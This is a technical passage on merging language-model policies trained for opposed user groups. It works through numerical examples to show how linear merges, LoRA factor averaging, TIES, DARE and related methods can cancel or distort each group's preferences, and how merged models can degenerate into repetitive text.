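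The equal merge is not on the Pareto front, because the last row of the table is better for both groups. Connectivity still holds, since the merge is far better than the coin toss, so a developer who checked only for connectivity would miss the problem.

The practical lesson is to treat the merging weights as something to tune. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) argues that the mapping from group weights to the best merging weights is intricate and that copying one to the other can give poor results. It also contains a theorem that merging has no optimality guarantee in practical scenarios. In the image-captioning experiment of Rame and colleagues, copying the weights was close to optimal, and so was picking λ on separate data. Only the latter would have caught the problem in the Bone Soups example. (Xie and colleagues' own remedy is to train each policy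 on a blend of the rewards.)

Tuning requires the two rewards to be on a comparable scale, but a reward model's scale depends partly on how consistently its annotators chose. Under the usual model of choice, consistent choices produce larger differences in reward than inconsistent ones, so a group can show large reward differences because its annotators were careful.

### When both groups would rather have either end

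Real rewards don't have to curve downwards between the two policies. With one parameter again, and the policies at t = 1 and t = −1, the rewards between them could be 3t² + t for the plain group and 3t² − t for the expert group.

| Policy | Plain group | Expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy, t = 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Expert policy, t = −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 3 | 3 |
| Equal merge, t = 0 | 0 | 0 |

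Connectivity fails so badly that each group would prefer the other group's policy to the averaged policy. For example, an answer about sleep might open with a simple sentence on bedtimes and then move into unexplained physiology. The group that prefers plain language can't follow it, and the expert group finds it thin and muddled.

This merge fails because it lowers q, the average of the two groups' rewards, not because the groups disagree. Any two rewards can be written as q + s and q − s, where q is their average. If a merge does worse than the coin toss for both groups, adding the two shortfalls cancels s, so q must have fallen. In the table, q is 3t², which falls from 3 at either end to 0 in the middle. When both groups lose against the coin toss, the merge has damaged something they both value, such as fluency or a consistent style.

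That makes the loss interference by definition. A single policy could in principle match the coin toss by giving the plain answer half the time and the expert answer the other half. Averaging the weights differs from mixing the answers. Rame and colleagues show that a merge approximates an average of the two models' predictions, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between their weights. In their captioning experiment, averaging the predictions worked better than averaging the weights but required running both models.

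*Self-Soupervision* (2026) describes only a few known cases in which connectivity holds between policies that share a base model. It includes fine-tuning on different rewards among them, based on the rewarded soups experiments. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports a more recent positive case, comparing language models trained by two quite different algorithms, evolution strategies and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed smoothly along the line between the models, and no intermediate model collapsed. However, both algorithms were used to improve performance on the same tasks, so neither rewarded undoing what the other model had learned.

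*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports that models trained on mathematics with some pairs of methods could be interpolated smoothly, but that there was a sharp barrier between a DPO model and a model trained with a method called RIFT. The evidence for this barrier is weaker than the claim suggests, because the three losses reported along the path (3.82, 7.06 and 8.64) rise steadily, whereas the loss at a barrier should be higher than at both ends. The loss measure also penalises models that reason at length before answering, as the DPO model did.

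Connectivity can also hold on one measure and fail on another. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) merged reward models that judge images. The merged models' accuracy at predicting human preferences stayed above the straight line between the two original models' scores, while their accuracy on visual understanding questions fell below it. For the plain and expert groups, a developer should plot how each group's score changes as the merging weights change, along with qualities that neither reward model captures well, such as factual accuracy.

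### The rewarded soups experiments

Rame and colleagues tested their method in 2023 on text, images and a simulated robot. For some tasks they compared whole fronts by hypervolume, which in their paper is the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. (Xie and colleagues use a version in which higher is better.)

| Task | Rewards | Merging compared with joint training |
|---|---|---|
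| Reuters news summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | Worse: 0.367 against 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | Slightly better: 1.176 against 1.186 |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | Equal: 0.140 each |
| Image captions | BLEU1, METEOR | Worse |
| Image generation | Two aesthetic scores | Better |
| Image generation | The same two and a safety score | Worse |
| Locating objects | Small, medium and large objects | Similar; both match the starting model |
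| Simulated walking | Risky, cautious | Slightly worse |

BLEU1, ROUGE and METEOR are formulas that score a caption by its overlap with captions written by people.

The summarisation experiments come closest to merging group policies. They used LLaMA-7B policies that wrote one-sentence summaries, with one reward model scoring completeness and the other faithfulness to the source. Every merge scored above the straight line between the two policies, as connectivity requires. The area was 8% larger than with joint training on Reuters and 1% smaller on Reddit. These rewards are in tension, because a fuller summary has more chances to be wrong, but they are hardly opposed, since nobody wants an unfaithful summary. The rewards were even closer in the question-answering and assistant experiments, because all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate.

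Across the captioning and image experiments, the more similar the rewards were, the better merging performed relative to joint training. The clearest example is the safety score, which rose as image quality fell because the detector flagged poor images less often. When it was added to the two aesthetic scores, joint training outperformed merging.

In another captioning result, merging each policy with a third, jointly trained policy gave better trade-offs than merging the two directly, which suggests that the straight line between two policies can miss part of the front. Doubling the training steps did not break connectivity on either news summaries or captions.

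#### Object sizes

The object experiment seems to show real cancellation. Given a description, the model had to draw a box around the matching object in a picture. Rame and colleagues trained three copies, rewarding them for accuracy on small, medium and large objects respectively. Training for small objects made the model worse at large ones. The equal average of all three copies only matched the starting model's performance, as did joint training on the three rewards.

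Small and large objects come with different inputs, so a network can respond differently to each, and the rewards don't force it to choose between them. In the similar one-parameter example, the best compromise is to change nothing. The starting model had already been fine-tuned for this task, so joint training may have only matched it because there was little left to gain, or because the training was too weak. The conflict is harder to resolve when two groups want different answers to the same question about sleep, because the input doesn't differ between them.

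#### Risky and cautious walking

The walking experiment uses rewards that conflict over the same behaviour. A simulated humanoid earned a reward equal to its speed minus α times its effort, measured by the squared size of its actions. The risky policy was trained with α = 0 and the cautious one with α = 1. Merging them gave a smooth range of compromises, all above the straight line between the two, and the result held when Rame and colleagues varied the training settings. Joint training with equal weights (α = 0.5) did slightly better than the merges.

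In terms of q and s, the shared part is speed minus half the effort, and the groups are opposed over the other half of the effort. They therefore have plenty in common for a merge to keep. The policy was also a small six-layer network, so this result is a weak guide to language models.

Rame and colleagues concede that merging is likely to do less well when rewards are "fully antagonist", for two reasons. They expect policies trained on such rewards to move further apart, which could break connectivity, and they expect the rewards to differ more in steepness, which loosens the paper's bound. But opposed rewards don't have to differ in steepness. In the one-parameter example, the groups want opposite things, their rewards are equally steep, and the merge is optimal. For the plain and expert groups, losing connectivity is the more serious worry.

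### One preference from each pair

Jang and colleagues come closer to opposed groups, at least in the policies they trained. Starting from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, they made six policies in three opposed pairs:

| Dimension | One policy | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can understand it | Only a PhD student in the field can |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
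| Style | Friendly and funny | Unfriendly |

Each merge took exactly one policy from each row, so a single answer could satisfy all the combined preferences.

The main competing method was prompted joint training, in which a single model was trained on all eight preference combinations and given the user's preferences in its prompt. A judge compared each pair of answers on each of the three preferences, and the answer that was better on more of them won. The win rates exclude ties.

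| Judge | Merging, average against five rivals | Prompted joint training, average against five rivals | Merging against prompted joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| Crowdworkers | 55.3% | 58.7% | 43.8% |

GPT-4 ranked merging first of the six methods, and the 24 crowdworkers ranked it second. The head-to-head figures come from 328 decided comparisons for GPT-4 and 153 for the crowdworkers. If the two methods were equally good, gaps this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten in both sets of comparisons, so neither set establishes a winner. The crowdworkers are the more independent judges because GPT-4 also supplied the preference labels for training. Jang and colleagues selected a version of each policy by its average reward on the same 50 prompts they used for evaluation, which may slightly inflate the trained methods' results.

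With a sassy and a sarcastic style added, merging beat the retrained joint model in 59.1% of decided comparisons, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

These are good results for combining one user's different wishes, but they don't address the problem of the plain and expert groups. Even the prompted model used for comparison didn't have to compromise between opposites, because its prompt specified which side the user was on. A test for opposed groups would average two policies from the same row and ask people on both sides to judge the answers.

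### Averaging LoRA factors by mistake

Jang and colleagues trained with LoRA, as many developers would, and so did Rame and colleagues for their language models. Using LoRA can lead to cancellation when the policies are averaged, even where the groups do not disagree.

Apart from the scaling constant, a linear merge of two LoRA adapters should average their products BA:

λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂.

It is easy to average the factor matrices B and A separately instead, which gives

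(λ₁B₁ + λ₂B₂)(λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂).

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies this out and shows two errors. The updates B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ are weighted by λ₁² and λ₂² instead of λ₁ and λ₂. The product also contains two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which combine one matrix from each adapter and which neither training run produced.

In the smallest case, each factor is a single number. If the first adapter is (1, 1) and the second is (−1, −1), both products are 1, so the two policies are identical and any sensible merge should leave them unchanged. But averaging the factors gives (0, 0), so the merged update is zero. The merged model would behave exactly like the base model, and a developer might conclude that the groups' preferences were irreconcilable.

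Averaging the factors can also cause the opposite error, leaving a nonzero update where the two groups' updates should cancel. The adapters (2, 1) and (−1, 2) encode updates of 2 and −2. Their factors average to (0.5, 1.5), so the merged adapter has an update of 0.75, which neither group's training produced.

Subtracting the wrong merge from the right one gives the error exactly:

λ₁λ₂ (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

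The error from averaging A and B separately disappears if the adapters have the same A or the same B. A developer who uses the same frozen A for every group can average the B matrices without this error. Separately trained adapters usually share neither factor, because A is typically initialized at random and the same update can be factored in infinitely many ways. Sharing a base model keeps the original weights in the same order across policies, but it does not align the adapters' factors.

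A similar problem can arise without LoRA. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* points out that an attention layer depends on the product of its query and key matrices, so flipping the sign of both leaves the model unchanged but ruins the weight average. Fine-tuning is unlikely to flip a whole matrix when the models start from shared weights, but LoRA factors have no shared starting values to prevent a flip.

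The damage in practice is harder to measure. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) warns that the cross terms can significantly reduce performance, because one adapter's B was not trained to work with the output of another's A. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports an average loss of over 10% from merging the factors separately.

Part of a loss like this can come from shrinking the updates. Averaging the factors of N adapters gives each adapter's update a weight of 1/N² instead of 1/N, so with two policies each update is half as strong as intended. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, report that a scaling error in their merge at first looked like a loss caused by merging. They had trained a separate adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles. With the scale corrected, merging the factors of four or more adapters kept 95% to 101% of the separate adapters'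 scores on questions asked with the article in view, and merging the products kept 93% to 99%.

That result does not show that factor averaging is safe, because the test barely distinguished between adapters. An adapter trained on an unrelated article kept 88% to 97%. The score mostly measured a general skill at finding answers in a text, which every adapter had learned. On a test of recall without the article, merges of 16 or more adapters recovered only 12% to 16% of the specialists' gain over the base model, while joint training recovered 94%.

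Merging group policies could likewise keep what they all learned and lose what each learned for its own group. A score that mostly reflects the common part would not show this loss. The analogy is loose, since each of 16 adapters gets a sixteenth of the weight, while each of two group policies gets half.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) merges adapters trained on preferences. It splits each adapter's update into standard components, rotates the components of all the adapters to align them as closely as possible, and then averages them. This addresses cancellation caused by mismatched orientations, but the product of the averaged components still mixes parts of different adapters.

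For two groups, the exact merge is simple, so there is little need for a workaround. The developer can multiply out each update and add the weighted products to the base model. To keep the result as an adapter, they can place λ₁B₁ and λ₂B₂ side by side in one matrix and stack A₁ on top of A₂ in another. Their product is exactly the weighted average of the updates, but the adapter's rank doubles.

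A quick way to test whether merging software does this correctly is to flip the sign of both factors in one adapter, which leaves that policy unchanged, and merge again. If the merged model changes, the software is averaging factors, and any cancellation it has produced is not evidence about the groups.

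## How TIES and DARE settle conflicting updates

In a linear merge, the weights on the policies add up to one. Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues built on task vectors, drops that restriction. It adds the task vectors together, multiplies the sum by a scale λ, and adds the result to the base model:

θ_merge = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂).

With two policies, λ = 0.5 gives the equal average and λ = 1 applies both updates in full. TIES and DARE follow the same procedure but change the task vectors before or while combining them. Both were designed to combine models trained on different tasks. For opposed groups, the key issue is how each method treats a parameter that the groups' policies have moved in opposite directions.

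### What the scale can repair

Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 on validation data. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, but the best value varied a good deal between combinations of tasks. When they subtracted the toxic task vector from GPT-2, they used the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original model's. A developer merging group policies could use a similar limit to protect text quality.

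To see what λ does for opposed groups, split the task vectors into a shared part a = (τ₁ + τ₂)/2 and an opposed part c = (τ₁ − τ₂)/2. Then τ₁ = a + c and τ₂ = a − c. If each vector has its own scale, the merged update is

λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ = (λ₁ + λ₂)a + (λ₁ − λ₂)c.

The sum of the two groups' scales sets the strength of the shared part. The difference between the scales determines which group's direction the merged update follows on the opposed part, and how strongly. With a single λ for both groups, the difference is zero and the opposed part cancels. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 doubles the shared part but leaves the opposed part at zero.

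Conflicting updates are a smaller problem when the models have learned different tasks. Ilharco and colleagues found that such task vectors were usually close to perpendicular, and they speculate that this is why adding them causes little interference. Still, the best sum of eight image-classification vectors reached only 91.2% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 99.4% for joint training.

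### The four steps of TIES

Yadav and colleagues designed TIES to deal with two ways averaging shrinks useful changes. One model may have changed a parameter a lot while the others barely touched it, or two models may have changed it in opposite directions. TIES stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and the method has a fourth and final step, rescaling.

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the k% of values that are largest in absolute size and set the rest to zero. Call the trimmed vector of group g τ̂_g.

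2. **Elect a sign.** For each parameter i, add up the groups' trimmed values and take the sign of the total: γᵢ = sgn( Σ_g τ̂_g,i ).

3. **Average the agreeing values.** Let Sᵢ be the set of groups whose trimmed value has the sign γᵢ. The merged value is their mean, mᵢ = (1/|Sᵢ|) Σ_{g ∈ Sᵢ} τ̂_g,i. Zeros and values with the losing sign count neither in the sum nor in the number of groups.

4. **Rescale.** Multiply the merged vector by λ and add it to the base model: θ_merge = θ₀ + λm.

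For developers without validation data, Yadav and colleagues recommend k = 20 and λ = 1. They chose k = 20 because, across eleven tasks, models that kept only the largest 20% of their changes did about as well as models that kept them all. Because step 3 already takes an average, λ = 1 in TIES corresponds roughly to λ = 1/n in task arithmetic with n models.

Suppose the policies have five parameters and the developer keeps the three largest changes in each task vector. The plain group's vector is τ₁ = (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and the expert group's is τ₂ = (−0.6, −0.4, 0.7, −0.9, 0.05).

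| Parameter | Plain group | Expert group | Equal average | After trimming | Total | TIES, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 and −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.45 | −0.5 and 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.15 | 0.6 and −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

TIES handles parameter 3 as intended. It keeps the expert group's full change of 0.7, whereas averaging it with the plain group's 0.1 would have nearly halved it. Both groups wanted an increase in parameter 5, but TIES trimmed both changes because they were too small, so the merge loses a point of agreement.

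The two groups' updates move parameters 1 and 4 in opposite directions, so averaging them nearly cancels the changes to both. TIES keeps the plain group's change to parameter 1 and the expert group's change to parameter 4, each at full strength. The merge therefore lowers parameter 4 by 0.9, although the plain group's training raised it by 0.6.

TIES with λ = 1 never sets a disputed parameter strictly between the two sides, except at zero in an exact tie, so the merge can end up far from both policies. In the example, the equal average is 1.08 from each policy. The base model is 1.16 from the plain policy and 1.35 from the expert policy, while the TIES merge is 1.64 and 1.40 away, respectively. If each group's reward fell with the square of the distance from its own policy, both groups would prefer the base model to this merge.

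Such rewards are the worst case for TIES, because some linear merge is always optimal for them. TIES can help more when both groups would prefer either group's policy to a compromise between the two. But it chooses between the groups separately for each parameter, so it can help only if the chosen values work well together.

### Sign election as a weighted vote

The second step of TIES amounts to a vote on each parameter, with each group's vote weighted by the size of its trimmed update. The consequences below follow from the formulas, not from experiments. The formulas don't show how much each consequence matters in a network with billions of parameters.

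**Larger updates have more influence on the merge.** If every value in the expert group's vector doubles, trimming keeps the same three parameters, but the group's value for the first becomes −1.2, which outweighs the opposing 0.8. The merged value then changes from 0.8 to −1.2. A group can therefore gain influence through longer training or a higher learning rate, even if its members feel no more strongly than before. For example, Ren and colleagues got a much longer task vector from supervised fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning, and a policy with the longer vector would probably prevail on most disputed parameters if the two were merged. Trimming doesn't correct for this, because it ranks values only within each vector.

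A linear merge also favours the larger update, but gradually. As the expert group's values grow in magnitude, the average on parameter 1 falls steadily from 0.1. The TIES result stays at 0.8 until those values have grown by a third, then jumps to −0.8. When two opposed updates are nearly equal in size, chance differences such as the random seed can determine which one TIES keeps.

A developer could remove the overall advantage by rescaling the task vectors to the same length before the vote. Rescaling doesn't change any result in the example, because the two vectors already have similar lengths. The vote still wouldn't measure how much each group cares, because a group whose training concentrated its changes in a few parameters would win the vote on those parameters and lose it on the rest.

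With three or more policies, smaller changes in the same direction can together outweigh a larger opposing one. Suppose two groups each raise a parameter by 0.5 and a third lowers it by 0.9. The changes sum to 0.1, so TIES keeps only the positive ones and averages them to get 0.5. The third group has no effect on that parameter, and the result would be the same if its change were −0.1. An equal average of all three changes would give about 0.03. If the third group's change were −1.1, the sum would be negative and the other two groups would have no effect.

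The vote does not account for how many people each policy represents. If a developer trains separate policies for younger and older users, who both want plain answers, and one policy for experts, the preference for plain answers gets about twice the votes. To represent groups by size, the developer would have to multiply each task vector by a group weight before the vote. Even then, a group with 30% of the weight might lose nearly every disputed parameter, much as a party with 30% support in every district may win no seats.

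**The winning updates may not work together.** A network's layers combine their parameters, so the right value for one parameter depends on the others. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, both of which start at 1. Training changes them by (0.5, −0.4) for the plain group and by (−0.4, 0.5) for the expert group. Both policies then multiply the input by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so they behave identically.

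TIES finds a sign conflict on both parameters. The updates sum to 0.1 on each, so TIES keeps the positive update both times, and the merged model multiplies the input by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The equal average gives 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.10, which is also wrong but much closer. The groups agree completely about behaviour here, but TIES settles each conflict separately, without checking that the values it keeps form a coherent policy, and produces behaviour neither group wanted.

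### What the experiments say about the vote

When TIES settles a parameter against a group, the merged model moves that parameter in the opposite direction from the group's own policy. Yadav and colleagues measured the effect of such reversals by randomly flipping the signs of changes in single-task models. Performance fell steadily as they flipped more of the largest 20% or 30% of changes, a drop they describe as catastrophic. Flipping the rest had little effect.

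If two task vectors are unrelated and the developer keeps the top 20% of each, TIES would reverse about 5% of each group's kept changes. About a tenth of those changes conflict with a kept change from the other group, and each group loses half of these conflicts. If the vectors are nearly opposite and similar in size, every kept change conflicts with one from the other group. TIES then avoids cancellation, but the merged policy reverses about half of each group's most important changes.

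Sign conflicts do less harm when the models are trained toward the same goal. When Yadav and colleagues merged ten models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, TIES scored 72.2, against 59.9 for averaging and 71.8 for task arithmetic. If two training runs happened to move a parameter in opposite directions while learning the same thing, it hardly matters which direction the merge keeps. For the plain and expert groups, some conflicts will be accidental in this way and others will reflect the disagreement about length or vocabulary, but the merging formulas treat both kinds alike.

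The vote was also not the main source of the gains from TIES. Yadav and colleagues removed one step of the method at a time, using T5-base (a small language model) and (IA)³ (a fine-tuning method that learns only vectors for rescaling a network's activations).

| Version | T5-base | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Full TIES | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| No trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| No election; average all non-zero values | 73.1 | 69.6 |
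| Count the trimmed zeros in the average | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| No tuning of λ | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Removing sign election from TIES lowered scores by 1.4 and 1.1 points. Including zeros in the average and leaving λ at 1 each caused larger drops. Much of the benefit therefore came from keeping the merged changes large, which has little to do with choosing between opposing values.

When Yadav and colleagues merged only two models, TIES had no clear benefit over task arithmetic. Both methods kept nearly all of the specialists' accuracy, while simple averaging lost about 10%. The advantage of TIES over task arithmetic grew as they added more tasks. These are average results for compatible tasks, but they give no reason to expect the vote to prevent a merge of two opposed policies from failing.

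Choosing better signs could help much more. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from a jointly trained (IA)³ model instead of a vote, the merge's score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to joint training's 73.1. But a developer who already has a jointly trained model has little need for a merge. Yadav and colleagues also tried a method that needs less joint training. They averaged the specialists, trained the result jointly on 32 examples per task, and used its signs for the merge, which scored 67.7.

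Even with every sign correct, TIES can still merge opposed groups' updates badly, because a sign gives the direction of a change but not its size. If one group's update to a parameter is 0.8, the other's is −0.6, and joint training would compromise on 0.05, the correct sign is positive and TIES returns 0.8.

### DARE and the expected merge

DARE takes a different approach and drops changes at random. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced it after finding that fine-tuned models could lose most of their weight changes with little effect on performance. The name stands for "drop and rescale". For a chosen drop rate p, each value τᵢ in a task vector becomes

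0 with probability p, or τᵢ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p.

The developer does this separately for each policy and then merges the thinned vectors by task arithmetic, TIES or another method.

The rescaling keeps the expected value unchanged, since p · 0 + (1 − p) · τᵢ/(1 − p) = τᵢ. Expected values add, so the expected sum of two thinned vectors is τ₁ + τ₂, exactly as in task arithmetic. On the first parameter of the example, with p = 0.5, there are four equally likely results:

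| Values that survive | Sum on parameter 1 |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 |
| Plain group's only | 1.6 |
| Expert group's only | −1.2 |
| Neither | 0 |

The average is 0.2, which equals 0.8 − 0.6. With a drop rate of 0.9, both groups' changes survive on 1% of parameters, only one group's on 18%, and neither's on 81%. DARE thus removes nearly all direct clashes between parameters. But it settles each clash at random, with the same odds for both groups, so it doesn't determine which group's preference should prevail.

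Removing clashes at individual parameters doesn't remove cancellation from the network's behaviour. Each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of parameters, so the random gains and losses from DARE largely average out. Yu and colleagues found that after DARE dropped 90% of the changes, a model's internal representations still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) uses the law of large numbers to argue that the model's loss should also stay about the same.

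The same reasoning applies to the sum of two task vectors thinned by DARE. If the plain group's changes push a layer's output one way and the expert group's changes push it the opposite way, their effects on the output still cancel even when the changes are in different parameters. The better DARE preserves each policy, the more closely its merge will resemble ordinary task arithmetic.

Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They merged a 13-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions with one trained on mathematics. Using task arithmetic, the merged model scored 66.3% on a set of school mathematics problems, both with and without DARE. Adding DARE to task arithmetic improved smaller models by only 0.36% on average on language-understanding tasks.

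DARE made more difference to TIES, which had done badly on some of these merges. Under TIES, the merge of the instruction and mathematics models scored 15.8% on the mathematics problems, far below the mathematics model's own 64.2%, while its instruction-following stayed intact. TIES may have settled most of the disputed parameters in the instruction model's favor, but Yu and colleagues did not measure this. The instruction model and a coding model had separately solved 37% and 24% of one set of programming problems, but their TIES merge solved none, although it still followed general instructions fairly well. Applying DARE before TIES raised the scores to 36.2% on mathematics and 18.3% on programming.

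Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the trimming step. Once DARE has set most values to zero, TIES can trim zeros instead of useful small changes. The vote may also explain the improvement. With a drop rate of 0.9, any parameter that still has a change usually has changes from only one side, so few votes are contested. The expected value on parameter 1 falls from 0.8 under TIES alone to 0.26 with DARE added, close to the plain sum of 0.2. DARE may have helped TIES partly by making it behave more like task arithmetic, which scored higher in both cases.

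DARE also needs small weight changes. Yu and colleagues found that it worked when most changes were within about 0.002. When they measured a coding model's changes from a more distant ancestor, many were above 0.01, and dropping only 10% of the changes cut the model's score on the same programming problems from 63.4% to zero. This is probably because the random error grows in proportion to the change. At a drop rate of 0.9, the error's standard deviation is three times the original change. Their tests covered only supervised fine-tuning, so a developer should first apply DARE to each group policy separately and check that it still satisfies its own group.

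### Merging singular vectors

Some newer methods work with patterns across a whole layer instead of single parameters. A singular value decomposition writes a layer's update as a sum of components σuvᵀ, each of which turns one input pattern v into one output pattern u with strength σ. *Model Merging* describes TSV-M, which keeps the strongest few components from each task, rotates their patterns to the nearest mutually perpendicular set, and adds them up. On merges of 8, 14 and 20 image-classification tasks, TSV-M reduced the measured overlap between the tasks' patterns and raised accuracy considerably. This overlap can be easy to miss, because two task vectors may have a small cosine overall while their strongest components overlap substantially, according to a finding McClendon cites.

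TSV-M assumes that tasks can occupy separate directions after it rotates them apart. That is plausible for traffic signs and satellite images, which produce different input patterns. The plain and expert groups ask the same question about sleep, so their components may share an input pattern v and have nearly opposite output patterns u₁ and u₂. If both components have strength σ, simple addition gives the response σ(u₁ + u₂) to v, which is close to zero. TSV-M's rotation keeps the direction of this response but increases its length to σ. The disputed part still cancels, and TSV-M amplifies the small remainder the two outputs share, which might be useful agreement or only noise.

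Other methods have the same difficulty. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) describes KnOTS, which decomposes LoRA updates together and averages their input patterns. If two updates are exact opposites, their patterns are too, and the average is zero. *AdaRank* (2025) points out that decomposing each task's update separately leaves correlations between the components of different tasks, and it selects components to reduce the resulting interference. Selection can help when a component harms another task by accident, but if a component harms the expert group because it carries the plain group's preference, keeping or dropping it means choosing between the groups.

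### Learning the coefficients

Another family of methods learns how much of each task vector to use. AdaMerging adjusts one coefficient per task, or one per task and layer, to make the merged model more confident on unlabelled examples. Confidence is a reasonable guide when each example has one right answer, but when groups have opposing preferences, the merged model could become more confident just by adopting one group's policy.

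*CoMerge*, from September 2026, learns from the mistakes of a simple merge. Its base model, task vectors and text embeddings stay fixed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model there are 289 weight tensors to merge (the matrices and vectors that make up its layers), and each tensor has a separate coefficient for each of five specialists, which gives 1,445 numbers to learn. The training method is DPO, on preference pairs that need no human labels:

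1. Take 1,000 prompts from each specialist's own training set.
2. Use the specialist's answer as the preferred response.
3. Use the answer of a task-arithmetic merge with λ = 0.4 as the rejected response.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that the merged model favours the specialist's answers over those of the simple merge.

On a benchmark covering safety, instruction-following, mathematics, coding and several languages, CoMerge averaged 0.997, where 1 means matching the specialists. AdaMerging scored 0.979, task arithmetic 0.954, TIES 0.949 and DARE 0.908. The largest improvement was on instruction-following, from 0.869 with task arithmetic to 0.995. The rejected answers contributed to this, since training on the specialists' answers alone gave 0.928. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, however, CoMerge only equalled the best competing method.

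This training depends on every prompt having an obvious specialist. For a mathematics problem, the mathematics model's answer is a sensible target. The sleep question has two specialists, the plain policy and the expert policy. If the developer draws prompts from both groups' data, the plain answer will be the preferred response in one pair and the expert answer in another for the same prompt, and nothing in the prompt will indicate who is asking. The simple merge's answer is the rejected response in both pairs.

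That could penalize a good compromise. If the simple merge gives a medium-length answer that explains one technical term, and each group finds it acceptable, CoMerge would still treat it as a failure twice and push the policy towards the two extreme answers. At best, the result might resemble the coin toss between the group policies, which in the earlier table was worse for both groups than joint training. *CoMerge* acknowledges that a simple merge's answers are sometimes acceptable but treats this as noise in the labels, although it could be systematic for opposed groups.

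A developer could keep the coefficients but replace the pairs used to train them with both groups' own comparisons of the same answers, weighting the groups by μ₁ and μ₂. With two groups, there would be 578 coefficients. An answer acceptable to both sides could win under this training. This would be joint training restricted to combinations of the two task vectors, so it would give up some of the convenience of merging.

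## Repetition, lost fluency and self-contradiction in merged policies

A merged policy can score well on average while some of its answers are broken, so the developer has to check what it writes, whatever method combined the weights. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, found that merging models to suit diverse human preferences could cause localised text degeneration even when overall performance appeared to improve. They used sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and varying post-training, and merged them with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES (DARE followed by TIES). Some merges interpolated between models and others extrapolated beyond them.

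All the models were decoder-based, meaning they predict each token from the previous ones, as nearly all chat models do. Qing and colleagues contrast them with encoder-decoder models, for which merging had looked promising on standard language tasks.

*MixCE* (2023), following a 2020 definition by Holtzman and colleagues, uses "text degeneration" to mean text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. Incoherence is common when a model samples from its full probability distribution, and loops are common when it always picks the most likely continuation. Researchers don't agree on the cause. *DharmaOCR* (2026) reviews explanations based on decoding (the rule for picking tokens), repetition in the training data and the network's internal mechanisms, and concludes that decoding is not the only cause.

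### How an average hides broken answers

Suppose a merge improves 95% of answers by 3 points each but ruins the other 5%, which lose 40 points each. The average score still rises by 0.85 points.

Win rates can be even less sensitive to failures such as repetitive loops. Hugging Face's *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* lists results for models extrapolated beyond their preference-trained weights. For one of them, zephyr-7b-alpha, the win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 6.7% to 10.6%, and the length-corrected win rate rose from 10.0% to 13.6%. If extrapolation had also turned a random 5% of answers into loops, the uncorrected win rate would have been only about half a point lower, because the model was already losing most comparisons. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened.

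Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*, measured repetition directly. They merged two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, one specialised in mathematics and one in science, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The repetition rate was about 1% before merging. After merging with task arithmetic, TIES, DARE or another method called SCE, it was close to 100%. Four of their ten benchmarks show how uneven the damage was under task arithmetic:

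| Benchmark | Mathematics model | Science model | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 95.4 | 96.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 74.6 | 78.0 | 77.5 |
| BBH, varied reasoning | 48.2 | 61.1 | 75.3 |
| HumanEval, programming | 85.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |

The merge averaged 79.6 on the last three, better than either original model (69.4 and 74.9), so a developer who tested only those would have missed the failure. Testing only on competition problems, which are much harder than school problems, would not have revealed it either.

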